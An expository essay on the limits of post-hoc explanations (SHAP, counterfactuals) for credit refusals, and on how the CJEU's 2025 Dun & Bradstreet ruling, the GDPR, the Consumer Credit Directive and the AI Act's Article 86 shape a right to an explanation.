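An example with a single feature shows why the result holds. Let $x$ be an applicant's card use, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Here are three possible risk models:

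$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & x \le 0.5 \\ 3 - 2x & x > 0.5 \end{cases}, \qquad f_C(x) = \min(2x, 1)$$

All three give a risk of 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. There is only one feature, so completeness forces its score to be $1 - 0 = 1$ under all three. But if she reduces her card use to 0.9, her risk falls to 0.9 under $f_A$, rises to 1.2 under $f_B$ and stays the same under $f_C$. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which will happen.

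Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. The test's sensitivity is the probability that it recognises the second kind, and its specificity the probability that it recognises the first, each for the least favourable model. Whatever the test,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

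A coin toss achieves ½ for both, so no test can guarantee better than guessing.

This is a worst case, and lenders can rule out part of it. If a monotonicity constraint ensures that more card use never lowers the predicted risk, $f_B$ is impossible, but $f_C$ is still allowed. Even with the theorem, the SHAP score correctly gives the difference between the applicant and the baseline, which is close to what Regulation B's official interpretation calls for.

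To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the tests used small changes. On the images, every method was close to guessing.

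For a question about small changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether a feature has no effect within a distance $\delta$ or changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit. After $n$ runs on random values, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

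With $L = 1$, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and the estimate for ten features is about 20,000. A lender can easily do that many runs, but an applicant has no way to run the model.

### Checking explanations from the outside

Loan applicants could pool their refusal letters and look for contradictions in the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how many letters the applicants would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule together with the region in which it is supposed to hold. For example, a lender might say that it refuses everyone with debts and income similar to the applicant's. The rule fails if anyone in that region got a loan.

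The check therefore needs several people in the same region. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, an auditor needs a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, and that a number of this order is also enough. If a region holds one person in a million, a pool of 10,000 applicants will probably contain nobody else from it, and the explanation could be fabricated without anyone noticing.

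The regions shrink quickly as the number of features grows. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lies on three closely nested spheres, and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, as in the German loan data, that share is less than one case in a billion. The spheres are artificial, and a real credit model may be much smoother. They think that some rule-based explanations of data with few features can be audited.

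The proof doesn't cover SHAP because a SHAP score doesn't come with a rule or a region. This hardly helps applicants, who can't tell which other decisions should be consistent with theirs. Even a successful check would show only that the rules match the decisions, and a lender could still choose misleading rules that pass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't check explanations in complex settings and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

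### Why the model has to be simple

Better explanation methods might not remove these difficulties. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much the recipient of an explanation of one decision learns about the model. Before receiving it, she knows the decision and perhaps what kind of model the lender uses, so many models are still possible. The explanation rules some of them out. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining set of models has lower Rademacher complexity than the original set. Rademacher complexity is roughly how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

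By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if she knows only that the model is a smooth function, because the function could turn sharply right beside her exact position. If she also knows that the function never curves sharply, she can use the slope to estimate how the output changes nearby. For example, if the slope is −2 and the second derivative is always between −1 and 1, increasing the input by 0.5 must change the output by between −1.125 and −0.875.

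The same pattern holds for other methods. Counterfactual explanations become informative when the model's output can change only at a limited rate. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. That result doesn't directly cover the many credit models that add up the outputs of hundreds of shallow trees, since the sum can be far more complex than any one tree.

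Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single decisions are "meaningless" unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for similar inputs. They find it hard to imagine that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. "Meaningless" is too strong for some purposes, because their analysis assumes that the recipient already knows the data the model used. A refused applicant often doesn't, so a notice explaining the decision can help her spot an error in her file, even if she can't learn from it how the model treats other people.

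### A lender that chooses its own explanation

When engineers debug a model, several explanations are better than one, because everyone wants to find the fault. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that having several explanations becomes a problem when a bank explains a refusal to an applicant who may challenge it. The bank benefits from giving reasons that are hard to contest, and it makes all the choices the explanation depends on.

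The first choice is which method to use and with what settings. For one person in a dataset on incomes, SHAP gave great weight to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth. Counterfactual explanations allow even more choice, because many different changes can reverse the same decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each applicant in the German loan data, using a common kind of model trained on that data.

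The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In another experiment, the SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so a plausible-looking list of reasons is no evidence that the model learned anything sensible. The bank chooses the comparison data too, which can shift credit from one feature to another, as the two baselines did for the points scorecard.

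Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately manipulate explanations. But the argument holds even without manipulation, because each of these choices can be defensible on its own, so an examiner who dislikes the result may have no grounds to object.

Bordt and colleagues go further and claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. If that is right, even an examiner with the source code can't check whether the bank gave the correct reason. The invented risk score above supports this claim, because its formula is completely known and the best single reason still depends on the criterion. But the formula also shows that her job made no difference to the refusal, so some reasons are wrong.

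The bank also has less freedom if it has to use one method for everybody, because it can't tailor the explanation to each applicant. It could still pick the method that tends to give the reasons that draw the fewest complaints.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

The most direct response to such disagreement is to avoid models that need a separate explanation. Günther and colleagues cite Rudin, who in 2019 called for an end to explaining complex models after the fact because the explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". She proposed instead using inherently interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees or scorecards.

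Logistic regression, the simplest of the four models that Krishna and colleagues trained, showed little sign of the loss of accuracy that is the usual objection to simple models. On the German loans, it classified 74% of the test cases correctly, compared with 75% for a random forest, 70% for a neural network and 69% for boosted trees. On COMPAS, all four were between 82% and 84%. But these datasets are small and have few features, and the German test set had only 200 applicants. A lender with millions of records and hundreds of inputs might gain more from a complex model.

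An interpretable model also leaves some choices open. With the points scorecard, for example, a lender still has to decide whom to compare an applicant with. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to abuse, but knew of no research testing this where the parties' interests conflict.

### Fixing the method and testing stability

A lender that keeps its complex model could commit to an explanation method, a baseline and a grouping of features before it sees any applications. This would stop it from picking the most convenient explanation afterwards. The lender would still need good reasons for these choices, since a fixed method can consistently measure the wrong thing. Shanklin and colleagues' approach would help because it makes the lender state what a listed reason is supposed to mean. The lender could still influence the reasons through its choice of model.

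Günther and colleagues suggest giving an explanation together with the range of similar cases in which it stays valid. For instance, a lender could state that card use remains a main reason for the decision on anyone whose income and debts are within 5% of the applicant's. An examiner can test that statement by running the model on those cases. Stability alone isn't enough, because a system that gave "income" as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable.

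Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is right either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, which lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement. This might produce models that are easier to explain. But SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly on $f_A$, $f_B$ and $f_C$, and neither shows what would happen if the applicant reduced her card use.

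### Testing the decision directly

Bordt and colleagues advise that an examiner who can query a lender's model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data she chooses. Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that some questions can be answered by running the model repeatedly but not from SHAP scores. An applicant would still need reasons in her letter, but the examiner could check them by experiment.

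When explanation methods disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against a refusal, an examiner can run the model on the same application without the bankruptcy. If the predicted risk falls, the bankruptcy had raised it. If the risk doesn't change, the examiner should also remove the bankruptcy together with other unfavourable facts, in case any one of them is enough to keep the risk high.

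## What a court required for a refused phone contract

A US lender can meet its duty to explain a refusal by listing a few factors. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires something closer to an account of how the decision was made. In a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, the EU's highest court spelled out what that account must contain.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because the customer's credit standing was too low. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR. The company had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least had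 not properly explained why it couldn't.

That decision didn't settle what Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over, so when the customer tried to enforce it, the enforcement court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice. The phrase "logic involved" comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to the data a company holds on them and, if the company uses automated decision-making, to information about how that works.

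### The ruling

On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled in Case C-203/22 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of her personal data it used and how. The description is meant to let her understand and challenge the decision.

Handing over an algorithm is not enough to meet this standard, because it isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the press release doesn't use the term. A company could presumably comply in another way.

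The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A reason that did not affect the score does not meet that requirement, even if it sounds sensible and the customer easily understands it.

The Court also ruled that a company cannot decide for itself what to withhold as a trade secret. If it thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not impose a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

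The case then went back to Austria, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court decides the dispute. The Court of Justice's interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

### A score that counts as a decision

Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied an assessment, and the phone operator had refused the contract. This could leave a customer with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the operator may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency can say it didn't make the decision.

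The Court had largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) summarises the ruling as bringing an agency's score under Article 22 of the GDPR if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may make such decisions only in certain cases, for example when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. They must then let that person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

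National courts had disagreed on how much detail an explanation needed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the weight its system gave each factor across all cases, and Górski reports a similar view from Austria's Federal Administrative Court. The Court's adviser in the SCHUFA case had wanted the reasons for the individual result as well. The 2025 ruling makes it hard to defend disclosing only the overall weights. A model might give income half the total weight on average but refuse one customer because of her credit history. The average would not show her how the company had used her data.

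### Three explanations of one refusal

An invented credit score can be used to test candidate explanations. The agency adds one point for every €1,000 of yearly income and two for every year at the current address, and deducts 20 for each unpaid bill. Customers need 40 points to get a phone contract. The customer in this example has 22, but the unpaid bill in her file belongs to someone else with the same name.

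| Item | In her file | Her points | Average points | SHAP score | Value that would reverse the refusal on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €34,000 | 34 | 36 | −2 | €52,000 |
| Time at address | 4 years | 8 | 18 | −10 | 13 years |
| Unpaid bills | 1 | −20 | −2 | −18 | None |
| Total | | 22 | 52 | −30 | |

A SHAP ranking puts the unpaid bill first, so she would probably notice the mistake. If a false entry had scored lower, a list of the top one or two factors would have left it out. She also couldn't tell whether correcting the mistake would get her the contract. The −18 compares her with the average customer, who is well above the pass mark, and she doesn't know where the pass mark is. Together with the recorded values, the ranking partly shows which data the agency used and how, although a different baseline or method could change the order.

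The three counterfactual explanations in the last column are all true. If the agency tells her that she would have got the contract without the unpaid bill, she discovers the error and learns that correcting it is enough. If it tells her that she needed an income of €52,000, she learns nothing about the bill and may conclude that she is too poor for a €10 contract.

The full algorithm in this example is short enough for her to recalculate the score by hand. Real models can have hundreds of inputs and far more complicated rules, which is why the Court rejected the algorithm as an explanation. But even this short one contains the rule about unpaid bills without the entry in her file, so she couldn't tell from it alone that the agency had confused her with someone else.

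She would benefit most from the recorded values, the points for each, and the counterfactual about the bill. The agency could easily provide these for a scorecard. For a complex model, it would need an attribution method to assign the points, and would then have to show that the results match what the model did.

### Mistakes that a counterfactual can miss

A good deal of research supports the Court's suggestion of counterfactuals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2017, partly because they could help people contest decisions under the GDPR. They take little computation, and a company can produce them without disclosing how its model works. Almost anyone can understand a sentence such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher", whereas a SHAP plot takes some training to read.

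In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) accept these advantages but doubt that counterfactuals help much when someone wants to contest a decision. They distinguish contestability from recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time and assumes that the first one was sound. Contestability gives her grounds to demand that the company revoke or review its original decision. The useful counterfactuals for recourse involve things she can change, such as her savings, while those for a challenge often involve things she can't change and that shouldn't have counted, such as her ethnicity.

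In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank's system refuses a woman called Aisha a mortgage because of a high debt-to-income ratio, but the ratio is wrong. A clerk may have mistyped a figure, the bank may have used the wrong formula, or the data may be out of date. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it mentioned the ratio, because Aisha could then work out her real ratio and see that it was already low enough. They point out that the bank could instead show her its record and ask whether it was correct.

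This is a strong objection to counterfactuals on their own, and the invented phone customer has the same problem. It is a weaker objection to the ruling, because the Court requires the company to make clear which personal data it used, and mentions the effect of changing those data as one way to make the explanation intelligible. If Aisha received the debts, the income and the ratio that the bank had used, she could find all three kinds of mistake. Whether people can find such mistakes therefore depends largely on whether companies disclose the recorded values or only categories such as "financial information".

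Huang and Grote's second objection is that the company chooses which counterfactual to give. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, as Bordt and colleagues found, and a company that expects a challenge has a reason to pick a harmless one. Requiring the company to give the smallest change that reverses the decision doesn't solve this. Suppose an applicant would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he had been white. Even if the first counts as the smaller change, the second gives him grounds for a complaint.

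Checking for such grounds takes more than one query. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Only the combined change reveals the discrimination. If there are $k$ characteristics that shouldn't count, and each has just one alternative value, a complete check requires

$$2^k - 1$$

counterfactuals, which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five.

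The proposed remedy is to let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number is limited because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The phone customer could ask what would have happened without the unpaid bill only if she knew it was in her file, so the data has to be disclosed first. Case workers would also cost money, and a company seems unlikely to pay for one over a €10 contract.

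### Errors nearby and errors in the decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes the more fundamental criticism that counterfactuals and similar explanations can reveal an error near a person's case but can never show that the decision about her was wrong.

Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that a customer with data $x$ will pay, and let $\tau$ be the threshold above which the company accepts people. The company doesn't know $p$, so it uses a model's estimate $\hat{p}$. It also may not have her true data $x$, only the data $\tilde{x}$ in its file. By the company's own standard, it has wrongly refused her if

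$$p(x) > \tau \quad \text{but} \quad \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) \le \tau$$

To overturn the refusal, she would have to show that this is the case.

In one experiment, a model trained on German loan data refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks, but would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks more should not turn a refusal into an approval, but this inconsistency doesn't show whether the refusal or the approval was the mistake.

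Suppose, for example, that $x$ is a number between 0 and 1, the true probability of payment is $x$, and the threshold for acceptance is 0.5. For values of $x$ below 0.5, the model wrongly estimates the probability as $2x$. It gives a customer at 0.2 an estimate of 0.4 and correctly refuses her. If she were at 0.26, the model would estimate 0.52 and accept her, although her true probability would be only 0.26. The counterfactual exposes a real fault, but correcting it would mean refusing customers at 0.26 as well.

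Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods. If LIME shows that a larger loan request raises the chance of approval, this can prove that some of the model's estimates nearby are wrong, though every nearby decision might still be right. Anchors are rules that nearly guarantee the same decision for similar people. An anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb, such as one about savings, shows that some nearby decision is wrong, but not which one.

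The logic holds, but the standard is a demanding one. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and they ask only for the first. The Court's requirement that the explanation enable a person to challenge the decision fits this lower standard better, since people normally challenge a decision before anyone has proved it wrong. The loan applicant would have an excellent case for a review. The model that refused him was a badly overfitted decision tree, which got 68% of test cases right when approving everyone would have got about 70%. (He was also an extreme case, because the researchers picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual.)

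### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to reverse a decision.

Wrong data gives a customer the clearest grounds for challenging a refusal. If she proves that the unpaid bill isn't hers, and the same model gives her a passing score of 42 points without it, the company can't defend the refusal without rejecting its own model's result. To find this out, she needs to see her data and test corrected values. If her score without the bill were a failing 38, the company should still correct the mistake, but the correction wouldn't change the outcome.

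Another kind is evidence that the model never considered. If a school's software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce early drafts and the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional evidence never increases an ideal decision-maker's average number of mistakes, at least if the decision-maker treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally bad. In practice, no model exists for weighing the drafts, so the student has to persuade a person. Article 22 provides for this through the rights to express a point of view and to obtain human intervention.

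The last is disagreement between equally good models. A lender could often have ended up with a different model by changing something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose it trains 100 models that perform equally well, and 30 of them would accept the customer. If she should be accepted, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If she should be refused, 30 are. A model drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

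$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(\text{share that accept},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

This bound is useful to know, but it falls short of what its proponents want because it applies to the process of choosing a model, before anyone knows which one the lender will use. Once the chosen model has refused her, whether the refusal is correct depends on whether she belongs among the refused, not on how the models split. A 30–70 split is a good reason for a person to look at the case again, but it doesn't show that this refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues find the same shortcoming in counterfactuals.

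They argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The ruling most strongly supports the first, since the company has to reveal which data it used, and information about how different data would have changed the result is close to a test with corrected values. A right to know how rival models would have decided is much more speculative, and it would oblige companies to train and check models they never intended to use.

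### What legal experts thought of the explanations

Before the ruling, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, had asked around 30 experts on the GDPR to judge such explanations for *The explanation dialogues*. They obtained nine completed questionnaires and six interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as a bank's in-house legal adviser and assessed explanations of two loan refusals. Only one of the refused customers was actually a high risk.

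Everyone saw a SHAP plot of the factors that influenced the model's decisions overall. Each expert also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP plot for the customer, two counterfactuals from the tool DiCE, and a pair of rules from the tool LORE, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome.

| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Good enough to contest the decision? | Good enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
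|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, this customer | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Rules (LORE) | 4 | No or undecided | Divided |

Counterfactuals came out best for contesting a decision, which supports the Court's suggestion, but with only six experts, one person's answer could decide a small majority. Most of the experts thought an average customer would find the counterfactuals unclear, which casts doubt on the claim that anyone can understand them. The format may be part of the reason, since the experts were shown tables of data and several wanted an explanation in plain text.

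One participant said that the counterfactuals let customers verify that the bank had entered their data correctly. But State and colleagues had printed the customer's own data next to the counterfactuals, so a customer could have checked the data without them. Although the comment seems to contradict Huang and Grote, it supports their recommendation to show people their records.

The experts' answers did not differ noticeably between correct and mistaken refusals. That is reasonable, because a customer needs an explanation before she can find out whether her refusal was correct. The DiCE counterfactuals were evidently better suited to recourse than to a complaint. Another participant thought they would please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but saw no way to use them to assess the risk of discrimination.

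### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Experts in two of the interviews argued strongly that an explanation should include a justification, and Górski bases his whole argument on this point. He thinks technical explanations serve the engineers who develop models, and that giving them to consumers produces a "regulatory fiction" in which a company complies on paper but the customer learns nothing useful.

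Górski's argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but people expect her to justify it with the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not with a record of her brain activity. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't just write that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise tell the customer the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and why these lead to a refusal.

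This would fill a gap. The phone customer can learn from the table above that her four years at one address earned her 8 points, 10 fewer than average, but not why the length of time someone has lived in a flat should affect whether they can have a phone. She might want to dispute that link, but neither SHAP nor a counterfactual gives a reason for it that she could challenge. Similarly, guidelines from European data protection authorities advise companies to explain why they consider each category of data relevant, as well as how they use it.

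However, a judge's written reasons are binding in a way that a bank's letter isn't, because another court can review them and overturn the verdict if they don't support it. A bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with what its model did, and the customer couldn't tell. The Court's words "actually applied" rule this out, so a justification has to build on a faithful account of how the company used the data.

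Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. He acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. In tests by Geng and colleagues, language models reliably named the right factors only when they were given the correct attribution ranking, so a fluent justification may still be wrong if the attribution behind it is wrong.

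### Rights under the Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

From 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive also gives rights to people who apply for a loan in the EU. As Górski describes Article 18, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing of personal data can express her point of view and obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

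The Directive applies more readily than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the automated processing only has to be "involved" in the assessment. A lender therefore can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal. The Directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and this information must be necessary and proportionate. If a counterfactual showed that an applicant would have got the loan with different friends on a social network, this rule would give her a basis for a complaint.

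Article 86 of the AI Act creates a more general right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a company or public body bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

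Article 86 requires the main elements of one decision, which a person can learn without being able to predict how the model treats anyone else. Explanations of single decisions may therefore satisfy the article, although Günther and colleagues doubted that they ever could, since such explanations reveal so little about a complex model.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. That seems right for loans, but a monthly phone contract may not count as credit under the Directive. A customer like the one in Austria would then have to rely on the GDPR, if the refusal was fully automated or the operator drew strongly on an agency's score. If an employee had genuinely weighed the score against other information, Article 22 might not apply, and Article 86 could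 be the only one of the three still entitling the customer to an explanation.
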